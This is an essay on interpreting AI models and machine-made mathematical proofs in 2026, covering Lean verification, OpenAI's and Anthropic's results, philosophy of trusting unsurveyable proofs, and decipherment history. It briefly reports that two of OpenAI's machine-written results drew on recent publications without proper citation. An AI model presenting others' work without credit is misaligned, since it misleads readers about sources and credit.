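Oh argues that interpretation can do more than supply guesses. Oh defends "post-hoc" methods, which explain a model after training, and compares their explanations with those of human experts. Studies by Bilalić and colleagues found that what experts pay attention to often differs from what they say they were thinking about. People still trust good experts because of their record, and Oh argues that people can accept approximate explanations of a model on similar grounds.

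In Oh's account, scientific knowledge comes from a cycle in which scientists interpret the model to form a hypothesis about nature, test it, and use the result to help choose what to look for in the model next. Explanations need only "bounded factivity", meaning they are true within stated limits.

The comparison with experts doesn't quite support the conclusion. A doctor's record of correct diagnoses is a reason to trust the next diagnosis, but not the doctor's account of how they reached it. Likewise, a model's accuracy is no evidence that an interpretation of it is right. Interpretations would need their own record of being right, which Oh's cycle could in principle supply. Oh also excludes methods that do no better than random at identifying the inputs a model relies on. Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) found that this rules out many popular methods, though methods designed for a particular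 task can be reliable.

A more recent review, *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026), sets a stricter standard for discovery. It requires that scientists be able to understand a model's structure, so that they can check the result, and to connect the model's content to existing knowledge. Without that connection, a claimed discovery is only a list of numbers and fits. This seems to conflict with Duede, since the knot theorem is a discovery even though its discoverers never fully understood the network. The two views are compatible if the requirement applies to the final claim and not to whatever suggested it, since the theorem itself easily meets the requirement.

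Gambhir and colleagues don't hold machine learning to a higher standard than the rest of physics. To describe how dark matter is distributed around galaxies, astronomers use formulas that fit their simulations, but they can't explain why those formulas have the form they do.

Researchers need to connect a model to existing knowledge, which is awkward when they want to find something new. The conference abstract *Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* notes that to translate a model's output into scientific concepts, people may have to rely on theories about the subject the model was supposed to teach them about. In Goodfire's study, 167 base pairs looked meaningful because biologists already knew how DNA wraps around proteins. If the model had also singled out 211 base pairs for a reason no biologist knows, the same researchers might well have dismissed it as noise.

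### Illusions of understanding

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned in *Nature* in 2024 that AI tools can give scientists "illusions of understanding", in which they believe they understand more than they do. Scientists may overestimate how well they can explain something because a tool predicts it well. They may also believe they are considering every possible hypothesis when they are limited to those that suit the tool, or wrongly treat the tool as objective.

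Interpretability could reduce the first of these illusions, since people who look inside a model may learn that it relies on something silly. It could also make the illusion worse. Scientists given an opaque prediction at least remember that they don't know where it came from, but a labelled feature and a picture of a smooth curve feel like an explanation even if nobody has tested the label.

Pleiades is an example of how scientists could miss hypotheses that a tool leaves out. Before building the detector, Prima Mente kept only the fragments that overlapped certain regions of the genome, where methylation differs between cell types relevant to Alzheimer's. Goodfire concluded that fragment length dominated the model's decisions, but it was comparing only the signals in those fragments, so a stronger signal elsewhere in the genome could not have appeared in the results.

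Curtis-Trudel and colleagues describe a related danger, "illusions of pursuitworthiness", in which a model makes ideas look more worth investigating than they are. For example, AlphaFold sometimes predicts a definite shape for part of a protein that has no fixed shape, and a biologist could waste months on experiments based on that prediction. They also worry that scientists will pursue poor ideas just because a model makes them quick and easy to investigate. Some structural biologists are calling for more work on how proteins fold, because AlphaFold's success at predicting the final shape makes that question easy to neglect.

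To test for an illusion of understanding, researchers could ask biologists to predict how fragment lengths will differ in people with, say, vascular dementia, and to say how confident they are, both before and after seeing the interpretation of Pleiades. The researchers would then measure the lengths. If the interpretation made the biologists more confident but no more accurate, it gave them an illusion of understanding. Similarly, Gambhir and colleagues recommend that anyone using these methods decide in advance what they would do in response to each possible result, so that they can't fit the interpretation to what they had hoped to find.

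## Reading machine-made proofs in mathematics

A computer can check a complete formal proof line by line, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Mathematicians can therefore often find out within hours whether a machine's proof is correct, while biologists may wait years to learn whether a model's hint about a disease was right. This also means that mathematicians can be almost certain a machine's result is right without having any idea why.

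Even in school mathematics, someone can know that a result is true without understanding why. The first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$. To prove this by induction, suppose it holds for $n$. The next odd number is $2n+1$, and $n^2+2n+1=(n+1)^2$. Someone can check every step of this proof and still think the result is a coincidence. If they draw $n^2$ dots in a square, they can see why it holds, because adding the next odd number of dots as an L-shaped border makes the square one dot wider and one dot taller.

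People usually have to understand a proof to write it, so a new proof has normally come with at least one person who could explain it. In 2026, proofs of some important results came without anyone who could explain them.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people and machines write proofs that a computer can check. A statement in Lean is a type of data, and a proof of the statement is a piece of data of that type. For example, a proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To prove that "A and B" implies "B and A", someone writes a function that swaps the pair:

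$$(a,b)\mapsto(b,a).$$

A small program called the kernel checks that the function returns the right type of data. It would reject $(a,b)\mapsto(b,b)$, because the second entry should be a proof of A. Long proofs consist of a huge number of such steps. The author can find them by any method, including guessing, because the kernel checks only the finished proof.

In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) recalls that writing formal proofs was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* shows how quickly that changed. In 11 days, Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean that prove the theorem, which states that $x^n+y^n=z^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. In its technical report, Anthropic says that the only Lean people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

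Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London leads a publicly funded project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he compiled Anthropic's code for the same theorem and ran the standard checking tool on it. He also inspected the roughly 100 lines that were neither definitions nor proofs, in case they hid a trick. In his Xena Project blog post *FLT*, he notes that the code follows a 1995 account of Andrew Wiles's argument. He already thought that argument was 99.9% likely to be correct, and said the formalisation "adds nothing" to the mathematics.

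### What a successful check leaves open

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a one-line "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean marked as correct (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*). Lean had two versions of a function that cuts a piece out of a text. When the requested piece was far beyond the end of the text, the logical definition returned an empty text, while the compiled version returned the entire text. Trail of Bits combined the two to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction like this, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

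The kernel had made no mistake. The proof used an option that adds an extra axiom, which in effect assumes the compiler is always right. Anyone can list the axioms behind a theorem with a single command, and the list would have clearly shown the extra one. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

A more stubborn problem is that the formal statement may not mean what people think it means. Lean defines 1/0 as 0, because it is convenient for division to return a number every time. Someone could therefore prove in Lean that there is a number $x$ with $1/x=0$, which is false in ordinary mathematics. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, cites a real case in which David Loeffler and Michael Stoll discovered, partway through a project, that a convention of this kind had changed the meaning of a theorem they had formalised. Every proof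 was still valid. The risk that an ordinary theorem is false despite a formal proof therefore has two parts:

$$P(\text{false})\le P(\text{Lean accepted a bad proof})+P(\text{the formal statement is wrong}).$$

The second is probably much larger than the first. Benjamin Collas, who works on arithmetic geometry at Kyoto University, suggests asking who wrote the formal statement and whether they finalized it before the model started. If one system wrote both the statement and the proof, the check mostly shows that the system was consistent with itself. Anthropic did well on this question because a person wrote the statement and a comparison tool confirmed that it matched the version in Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library.

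A successful check does not show that anyone understands the proof, because the proof checker's kernel handles the important step and the routine ones in the same way.

### The problems machines solved over the summer

In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture that, among $n$ points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than $n$. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five later papers that the disproof inspired, one of which claims to refute another well-known conjecture for real numbers.

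On 20 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Collas includes the counterexample among the results of machine search. According to the conjecture, a map made from polynomials has a polynomial inverse if a certain determinant, which measures how much the map stretches space near each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere. Mathematicians can check a counterexample by calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place, without knowing how anyone found the map. Three researchers published a formal verification in another proof assistant, Isabelle, the same month.

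The Next Web reports that Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, argued in August that the widely quoted AI breakthroughs are counterexamples rather than proofs. A counterexample is often easy to check but hard to learn from. Collas compares refuting a conjecture to pruning a branch that grew the wrong way, which doesn't show anyone where to look next.

The distinction had already begun to weaken at the start of August, when OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra, each with a Lean proof. They included positive theorems, such as new limits on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions. OpenAI put the total computing cost of finding them at about $2,000, though Collas takes this as the cost of each. Collas objects that OpenAI did not say how many problems the model had tried and failed to solve.

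After experts had spent several days with the nearly 250-page paper, Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent publications without citing them properly. Lean can't detect this, and no one could have discovered it without reading the argument, so it is decent evidence that human readers still find things a formal check doesn't.

### Navier–Stokes

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. It concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of a fluid:

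$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u=-\nabla p+\nu\,\Delta u+f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0.$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity, $p$ its pressure, $\nu$ its viscosity, and $f$ an outside force. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time.

The Clay Institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements, labelled A to D, as a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. A and B state that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, while C and D state that some smooth flow breaks down under some smooth force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove C and D.

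If a force is allowed, someone could write down almost any flow, including one that reaches infinite speed, and choose $f$ to make the equation balance, but $f$ would normally become infinite too. OpenAI's system found a shrinking, stretching vortex in which the enormous terms cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth. The result doesn't contradict A, so a fluid with no external force might still never break down. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* remarked that the claim in the published proof was narrower than the one in the announcement.

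About 10,000 AI agents, all running on an unreleased model, worked on the problem for 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the Lean version. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention who wrote the formal statement.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces the agents' strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built flows with singularities by combining infinitely many smooth layers, but with forces that were not smooth enough to win the prize. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had used AI models to extend the same strategy, and by 22 August they had a Lean-verified proof for the simpler Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Buckmaster called the first machine-written proof he saw "the most horrendous I have ever read". He suspects that OpenAI or its agents benefited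 from this work, which OpenAI denies. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that both projects relied heavily on Lean.

By 22 September, mathematicians mostly believed OpenAI's proof but had learned little from it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the Lean code compiled as expected and that there seemed to be a consensus that the result was correct. But he said of the 166-page written version that "the paper doesn't teach us much". It doesn't separate the important parts from the routine ones. James Maynard of Oxford found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from it.

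Mathematicians accepted the proof mainly because it passed a mechanical check. But before the Clay Institute awards its prize, a solution must appear in a qualifying outlet, stay published for at least two years and gain general acceptance, according to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours*. Nobody could therefore win the prize for this proof before the autumn of 2028, and OpenAI does not intend to claim it.

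### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had tried roughly 4,000 problems. If each family corresponds to one problem, OpenAI judged about 9% of the attempts worth publishing. Collas had wanted this kind of figure in August.

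Many of the manuscripts have Lean proofs, and OpenAI concedes that some of the others may contain mistakes. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel that includes Gowers, advised the company on the release without endorsing the findings. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the group had urged AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power behind such results. OpenAI published estimates of the computing power but not the prompts or the model's name, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

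One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, is never zero where the real part of its input exceeds 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis would lower that bound to 1/2. Zvi Mowshowitz credits Claude and Alpöge with a proof of the full hypothesis. Mathlib has contained a formal statement of the hypothesis for years, so a Lean proof of that exact statement would leave little room for a mistranslation. Experts would need to read a proof that exists only in prose.

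| Result in 2026 | Formal check | Human checking reported |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian counterexample, July | Isabelle | Three researchers published the formal verification |
| OpenAI's ten results, August | Lean, all ten | Experts found missing citations in two |
| Buckmaster and Alpöge on Euler, August | Lean | The authors were still improving the write-up in September |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, September | Lean | Buzzard compiled the code and inspected the unusual lines |
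| Navier–Stokes with a force, September | Lean | Mathematicians accepted it but had understood little by 22 September |
| 722 manuscripts, October | Lean for many | The advisory group had not endorsed them in early October |

Suppose every family did have a formal proof and one formal statement in 100 was wrong. About four of the 372 families would then have a proof of something other than the stated result, and only someone who read the definitions could find out which. If an expert needed three months to read each family, the whole release would take 93 years of work. By comparison, the model used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking for an average result.

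### What mathematicians want from a proof

In "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994), the Fields medallist William Thurston argued that "what we are producing is human understanding", so progress should not be measured in theorems. He compared measuring it that way to printing out the first 10,000 primes. He had learned this from his early work on foliations, ways of slicing a space into layers. He proved so many theorems so quickly, in such a formidable style, that other mathematicians left the subject, although interesting questions remained. In later work he put more effort into explaining ideas and deliberately left theorems for others to prove.

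Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, described the present situation similarly at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) lists his stages of solving a problem: producing a proof, verifying it, explaining it, and persuading other people to use it, until it eventually reaches the textbooks. Tao thinks AI is already good at the first two, but he warned of 100,000-line proofs that nobody understands, not even the people who wrote the prompts. He also pointed out that AI does well at mathematics partly because it learned from centuries of textbooks.

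The comparison of proof generation, verification and digestion seems to come from this talk. On 5 August, Collas added a figure to his essay that labels the stages "generation", "verification", "exposition" and "digestion", in a passage that quotes Tao's slides. Collas sees understanding as the product of mathematics, and theorems and proofs as its residue. If machines speed up the earlier stages but nobody speeds up digestion, the gap between the mathematics that exists and what people understand widens. He accepts that AI tools can also help with digestion, for instance by letting a doctoral student find out in an afternoon that a question was badly chosen.

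Tao went further in a remark quoted in Baker, *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, arguing that a premature AI solution can be "a net negative" for the subject because mathematicians pose problems mostly for the new ideas that attempts to solve them produce. Thurston's experience with foliations supports this a little, though his proofs were not machine-made. The five papers that followed the unit-distance disproof are evidence against it. The effect probably depends on whether people can extract ideas from a solution, and whether anyone still wants to once the problem has lost its prestige.

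Matt Baker agrees that the main point of mathematics is human understanding, but he says AI has already improved his own. He expects AI to soon match or exceed the most creative mathematicians. Managing AI systems would then resemble laboratory science, while digesting and communicating the results would be more like a liberal art.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which came out of a September 2025 workshop in Leiden, calls for action on the problems that AI creates for mathematical research. One of its complaints is that models often fail to cite the human work they draw on, and experts found this in two of OpenAI's August results. More than 3,000 people have signed the declaration. Gowers took part in the workshop but didn't sign, and he writes in his blog post *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* that concrete disagreement was not the main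 reason.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak is the most optimistic of the group about human understanding. In Windows on Theory's *Math after AI*, he observes that undergraduates routinely learn relativity and quantum mechanics, with brains much like those of cave-dwellers, because earlier scientists found good abstractions. He expects AI to compress its findings into similar abstractions. People might not follow every step, just as nobody checks by hand that a program multiplied two large numbers correctly. The history is encouraging, but somebody had to find the abstractions each time, and it often took decades. Trusting a program to multiply is also easier than trusting a new proof, because people already know what multiplication is and why the method works.

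### Relying on results that nobody understands

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko raised this issue in 1979, in a paper on the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it in 1976 by reducing it to well over a thousand cases and having a computer check them. Tymoczko thought a proof should be convincing, open to formalisation, and surveyable, meaning that a person can look it over from beginning to end. Nobody could survey the computer's part. He concluded that mathematicians who accepted the theorem were relying partly on something like an experiment.

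Tymoczko imagined a community of Martians whose greatest mathematician, Simon, announced more and more results that nobody else could follow, until "Simon says" became an accepted step in a proof. OpenAI came close to this in September, when it announced that a model had solved more than 100 open problems but did not say which ones. A Lean proof is different, because a sceptic can check it by computer without trusting the company that produced it. Collas points out that this makes mathematics unusual, since outsiders normally need an AI company's permission to check its claims about its models.

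Georges Gonthier's complete formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005 removed most of the remaining doubt about the cases, but people still wanted a proof that explained why four colours are enough. Thurston thought the controversy had been about this desire and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true.

John Hardwig's paper "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) shows that, long before AI, scientists were relying on results they couldn't check. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment or justified every part of it. He proposed that if A has good reasons to believe that B has good reasons to believe something, then A has good reasons to believe it too. He concluded that either people can know things without having the evidence themselves, or the knower is sometimes a community and not a person.

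In the physics paper Hardwig discusses, someone understood each part of the evidence, even though no one understood all of it. By contrast, there may be parts of the machine-made Navier–Stokes proof that no one has ever understood. Hardwig's principle could still apply if a program can have reasons, but mathematicians don't need to settle whether it can, because they can treat Lean as an instrument. People understand the rules of Lean's kernel, can read its code, and can check the proof with a second kernel that someone else wrote.

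In some respects an instrument is easier to rely on than an expert. Hardwig argued in 1991 that trust in a colleague's results depends on the colleague's honesty and competence, which outsiders find hard to judge. With a formal proof, the author's character doesn't matter. But a formal proof can't fully replace an expert, because mathematicians can ask a colleague why one approach worked and another failed. Collas complains that nobody can invite the machine that wrote a proof to a seminar. A chatbot could take questions, but OpenAI hasn't released the model that found the Navier–Stokes proof, and the model's answers would also need checking.

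A theorem can therefore be part of science even if nobody understands its proof, as long as people understand its statement. Mathematicians can cite the Navier–Stokes result, build on it, and stop trying to prove its opposite. Similarly, doctors have prescribed metformin for diabetes for decades, as Carter notes, although nobody fully understands how it works.

Carter's "legibility problem" is more serious: the risk that AI systems will express discoveries in concepts that don't correspond to human ones. People could then neither understand nor use the discoveries, which would be lost in an enormous volume of output. Carter proposes separate AI systems that explain discoveries instead of making them, public archives where people can question findings, and studies of how the concepts used by communities of AI scientists drift away from human ones.

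The mathematics of 2026 mostly avoids this problem because people chose the questions. Even if nobody understands a machine's proof about the zeta function, mathematicians know what the zeta function is. The problem would become severe if machines proved theorems about objects they had defined themselves. Collas believes no system yet chooses definitions worth studying, though he wouldn't bet that this will last. A checked theorem about an object that nobody can grasp would be true, but people could use it only by asking the machine. Such a theorem would be hard to call human knowledge, even on Hardwig's generous account.

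### Whether digesting a proof is research

Explaining Wiles's proof to graduate students is exposition, because other people already understand it. Nobody understood the Navier–Stokes proof in that way when OpenAI published it, so the first good explanation will have to contain something new. The work also resembles hermeneutics, because the reader has a difficult text, no author to consult, and no guarantee that the text contains a clear idea. Mathematicians who worked through Ramanujan's notebooks were in a similar position.

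Digesting a proof becomes research when it produces claims that could be wrong and that people can test. For example, one of OpenAI's ten results concerns sofic groups. A group is sofic if shuffles of finite sets can imitate any finite part of its multiplication table as closely as anyone likes, and OpenAI's model showed that some groups are not sofic. By 5 August, four days after the announcement, someone had asked on MathOverflow what the key new ideas in the proof were, which could be answered by exposition alone. By the same date, Francesco Fournier-Facio had posted a non-sofic group with an additional property, that no element except the identity ever gives the identity, however many times it is multiplied by itself. His example counts as research because it is a new theorem that others can check.

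Mathematicians could test a digest in several ways:

- **Altered theorems.** A reader who understands the proof should be able to predict which assumptions it needs. For example, they might predict that it still works for a weaker kind of force and fails without any force. They could then try to write the altered proof and have Lean check it.
- **Reconstruction.** If a two-page summary really contains the key idea, specialists who have never seen the proof should be able to rebuild much of it from the summary.
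- **Transfer.** A good idea should help with some other problem, as the unit-distance disproof seems to have done.

A controlled version would divide specialists into two groups, give one the original manuscript and the other the digest, and ask both to prove a related theorem that appears in neither. If half of the second group succeeded and only a tenth of the first did, the digest would contain understanding that readers couldn't easily get from the manuscript. With 25 people in each group, the trial would have a better than 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, but it might be hard to find 50 specialists in the same equations.

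None of these tests depends on how the model found the proof. OpenAI has published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of its 372 families. Mathematicians can use the ideas in these summaries even if the summaries are wrong about what happened inside the network.

The tests would work equally well on a machine-written digest. Barak warns that anyone hoping AI is inherently incapable of writing exposition will be disappointed. If he is right, people may not have to do most of the digesting themselves, but they would still have to read the result and learn to use it.

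## Historical cases of interpreting what nobody yet understood

Mathematicians can have a computer check a machine's proof that they can't follow, but scholars trying to read a lost script had no program to check their readings. Some reached readings that nearly every specialist now accepts, while others who were just as learned published whole books of readings that were wrong.

### Kircher's obelisks

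In 1655 the Jesuit scholar Athanasius Kircher finished publishing *Egyptian Oedipus*, in which he translated hieroglyphic inscriptions sign by sign into Latin. *Athanasius Kircher and the Hieroglyphic Sphinx* (Stolzenberg, 2013) compares one of these translations, of a text on an obelisk now in Rome, with the modern reading. In the modern reading, the text gives the name and titles of Ramesses II and lists the gods who favoured him. Kircher's version is more than 200 words long in English. It begins with "Supramundane Osiris, concealed in the center of eternity", who flows down through several worlds, and it recommends wearing a sacred object so that hostile powers don't interrupt the flow.

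Kircher was a capable scholar who correctly argued that Coptic, the language of the Egyptian church, descended from ancient Egyptian. He was also the first European to match a hieroglyph with the right sound. Like him, most of his contemporaries believed that hieroglyphs encoded sacred mysteries, although Stolzenberg notes that they doubted he had deciphered them.

He had no way to find out that a translation was wrong, because he took the signs for symbols of ideas and could adjust their meanings to fit the theology he expected to find. He also scoffed at the dull hypothesis that obelisks recorded things like the names of kings, which turned out to be right. People who label the features of a chess engine face a similar temptation to look for deep strategic ideas, when a feature may only track whose turn it is to move.

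### Champollion's two names

The Rosetta Stone carries a decree in Greek, in hieroglyphs and in demotic, a later everyday Egyptian script. Most of the hieroglyphic part is missing, and the only royal name left in it is Ptolemy's, written inside an oval ring called a cartouche. In *Letter to M. Dacier* (1822), Champollion reasoned that he could use two known names with letters in common to test whether the Egyptians spelled foreign names by sound.

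Champollion got the second name from an obelisk found on the island of Philae. The obelisk had Ptolemy's cartouche and another that ended with the signs for a woman's name, and a Greek inscription on its base mentioned Cleopatra. If the second cartouche spelled "Cleopatra", the signs for the letters the two names share should appear in the right places, and the signs for K, A and R should not appear in Ptolemy's name.

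| Sign in the second cartouche | Letter in "Cleopatra" | Ptolemy's cartouche |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Quarter circle | K | Absent |
| 2. Lion | L | Fourth sign, as expected |
| 3. Leaf | E | Two leaves near the end |
| 4. Bent flower | O | Third sign, as expected |
| 5. Parallelogram | P | First sign, as expected |
| 6. Hawk | A | Absent |
| 7. Open hand | T | Absent, although "Ptolemy" has a T |
| 8. Mouth | R | Absent |
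| 9. Hawk | A | Absent |

If the nine signs had been in random order, the lion, flower and parallelogram would all have landed in their correct places one time in 504. The two hawks would then have landed in the correct two of the remaining six places one time in 15. Both would have happened together one time in 7,560.

The hand sign did not fit, because Ptolemy's cartouche has a different sign for T. Champollion decided that the two signs stood for the same sound. An exception like this can ruin a decipherment, since someone who is free to add a second sign for any letter can eventually make any cartouche spell anything. Champollion defended his decision by pointing out that the Egyptian word for "hand" began with a T, that the other sign also stood for a feminine article beginning with T, and that both signs recurred in other names.

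He next tested his values on a cartouche from Karnak, where they gave A, L, an unknown sign, S, E, a second unknown, T, R and a third unknown. Reading the unknown signs as K, N and S gave ALKSENTRS, exactly how demotic scribes had spelled "Alexander". He could have picked those three letters to fit the name, but his earlier values had already fixed the other six. The new N then fitted the name of Queen Berenice in another cartouche.

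Champollion still thought that hieroglyphs mainly represented ideas, but he soon revised this view when he found signs for sounds in the names of native kings. Later scholars corrected him further. In 1866, 34 years after Champollion's death, Karl Richard Lepsius found the Decree of Canopus, another long text in the same three scripts as the Rosetta Stone. Scholars could now translate its hieroglyphs and check the result against Greek text that nobody had used in the decipherment, and the two largely agreed.

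### Ventris and a tablet he hadn't seen

Michael Ventris, an English architect, deciphered Linear B, a script on clay tablets from Bronze Age Crete and mainland Greece, without a bilingual text. *The Decipherment of Linear B* (Chadwick, 1970) describes how he did it. Chadwick, a classicist, joined the work in July 1952.

Ventris first sorted the signs into a grid without assuming any sounds. For example, the word for "total" ended in sign 12 in some lists and sign 31 in others. If these were different grammatical endings, the two signs probably had the same consonant and different vowels. He put signs with the same consonant in a row and signs with the same vowel in a column. With five vowels and 12 consonants, 17 sound values would determine the readings of 60 signs, and any wrong value would make a whole row or column wrong.

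In June 1952 Michael Ventris guessed that certain words in Linear B were Cretan place names. Amnisos, the harbour near Knossos, would be spelled roughly *a-mi-ni-so*, because every consonant in the script needs a vowel. He had provisional values for the first and third signs, and only one suitable word contained them, 08-73-30-12. His grid already had signs 73 and 30 in the same vowel column, as this spelling required. Sign 12 was then *so*, and another common name, 70-52-12, became *?-no-so*, which was presumably Knossos.

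With these values, other words began to look Greek. Unlike Kircher, Ventris reached an answer he hadn't wanted. He had spent months looking for parallels in Etruscan, and he called the Greek idea "a frivolous digression" that he expected to disprove.

But the spelling rules Ventris needed were loose. Signs beginning with *k* also had to stand for *kh* and *g*, and scribes left out *l, m, n, r* and *s* at the ends of syllables. Ventris and Chadwick read *ka-ko* as *khalkos*, "bronze". A reader can choose the two consonants in nine ways, end the first syllable in six and end the second in four, so the spelling allows at least 216 readings. Emmett Bennett, who was indexing the tablets, told Ventris that he disliked this freedom.

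Chadwick tried Ventris's values himself and in four days found 23 plausible Greek words, some of which Ventris hadn't noticed. The two men also independently arrived at some of the same values for further signs.

In May 1953 Carl Blegen carried out the decisive test of Ventris's values by applying them to a tablet he had excavated at Pylos in 1952. Nobody could study the tablet until it had been cleaned. The words beside pictures of three-legged pots read *ti-ri-po-de* where the tablet recorded two pots and *ti-ri-po* where it recorded one. Early Greek had a special form for exactly two of a thing, and these are the right forms of "tripod". The Greeks called handles ears, and beside pots with four handles, three handles and none, Blegen read *qe-to-ro-we*, *ti-ri-o-we* and *a-no-we*, which mean "four-eared", "three-eared" and "earless".

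Blegen could tell from the pictures what the words should mean, and Ventris had fixed his sound values before he saw the pictures. Bennett was convinced, and luck is a poor explanation for the match, even allowing for loose spelling. If 20 different three-sign spellings would have satisfied a Greek scholar as a name for a three-legged pot, a random assignment of 65 sound values would produce one of them about once in 13,000 tries, without counting the further evidence from the handles.

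A. J. Beattie, a professor of Greek at Edinburgh, objected that nobody knew whether Ventris had used the same words first to set the signs' sound values and then to support them. Chadwick answered with an English cipher containing the words XYZ, ZYX, XY, ZY, XYYZ and YZZ. Reading X, Y and Z as G, O and D gives "god", "dog", "go", "do", "good" and "odd". It doesn't matter which word the codebreaker guessed first, since a wrong guess would turn the others into nonsense.

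This is a good answer if people agree on what counts as nonsense, but loose spelling rules let more readings pass as sensible. The tripod tablet is stronger evidence because its pictures show what the words should mean. Beattie later alleged that Ventris had seen the tablet in advance. Blegen replied that it had been locked away until late July 1952, after Ventris announced his solution, and was illegible until the following year.

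The fit wasn't perfect, because one entry uses the form for two things beside the number 1, which Chadwick blamed on the scribe. Some of the rarer signs still have no agreed value, as the title of Judson's *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B* indicates. People can also read a tablet correctly without learning much from it. One tablet lists 14 women at Pylos, slaves of the priestess "on account of sacred gold", and nobody knows what the gold was or why it mattered.

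Researchers who interpret networks can copy most of this procedure. They could publish their feature labels and have someone else apply them to new inputs whose right answers don't depend on the labels. For a chess engine, the effect of an intervention that nobody has yet tried might determine the right answer.

Researchers interpreting superhuman models have no equivalent of Greek, the known language that Linear B turned out to record. Linear A, an older Cretan script, shares many signs with Linear B, so scholars can pronounce much of it approximately. But they can't understand it, because it doesn't seem to record Greek or any other language they know. A researcher who could reliably detect a concept that only machines have, but not explain it, would be in much the same position.

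### Galileo's telescope

Scientists have also had to decide whether to believe instruments that showed things no one could see without them. In August 1609 Galileo invited Venetian senators up a bell tower to look at distant ships through his telescope. Two hours or more later, the ships came close enough to see with the naked eye, and the senators could check what they had seen. In Rome in 1611, his guests used a telescope to read an inscription about two miles away.

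The philosopher Philip Kitcher uses the term "Galilean strategy" for testing an instrument where people can check its results, then trusting it where they can't. In 1610 Martin Horky, who attended a demonstration of the telescope in Bologna, wrote to Johannes Kepler that it worked wonderfully on Earth but gave false images of the sky, where some single stars looked double. His objection was reasonable at the time because most scholars believed the heavens were made of a different substance from Earth, and nobody had a good theory of how the telescope worked.

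Observations of the sky helped to answer whether the telescope showed real objects. When Galileo looked at the Pleiades, he saw the familiar stars in their usual places, along with dozens of new ones. The four moons he saw around Jupiter changed position from night to night but stayed with the planet, whereas spots caused by a flaw in the glass would also have appeared when he looked at other objects. Later in 1610, Kepler borrowed a telescope and had each observer draw the moons without seeing the others' drawings.

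When Galileo looked at the Pleiades through his telescope, he saw the stars people already knew as well as new ones. Similarly, when someone uses a sparse autoencoder to look for new ideas in a superhuman chess network, the same run should also find familiar ones such as forks, pins and the bishop pair. If it misses them, its unfamiliar features deserve less trust. Finding them is less reassuring than seeing the known stars was for Galileo, because bright and faint stars send the same kind of light through the lens, while a network may store unfamiliar concepts differently from familiar ones.

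People can also misinterpret what a good instrument shows. In 1610 Galileo reported that Saturn was three bodies in a row. Two years later the outer two had vanished, and he couldn't explain why. Christiaan Huygens solved the problem in the 1650s by proposing that Galileo had seen a thin ring, which is almost invisible when viewed edge-on.

### Two microscopes and a shared mistake

In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking asked why biologists believe in things they can see only through a microscope. One of his examples is the dense bodies in blood platelets, which appear as small dots under an electron microscope. To check whether the instrument might be producing the dots, biologists place the platelets on a tiny grid with lettered squares and look at the same squares with a fluorescence microscope, which detects light instead of electrons. They find the dots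 in the same places. Hacking thought it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if two unrelated physical processes produced the same false pattern.

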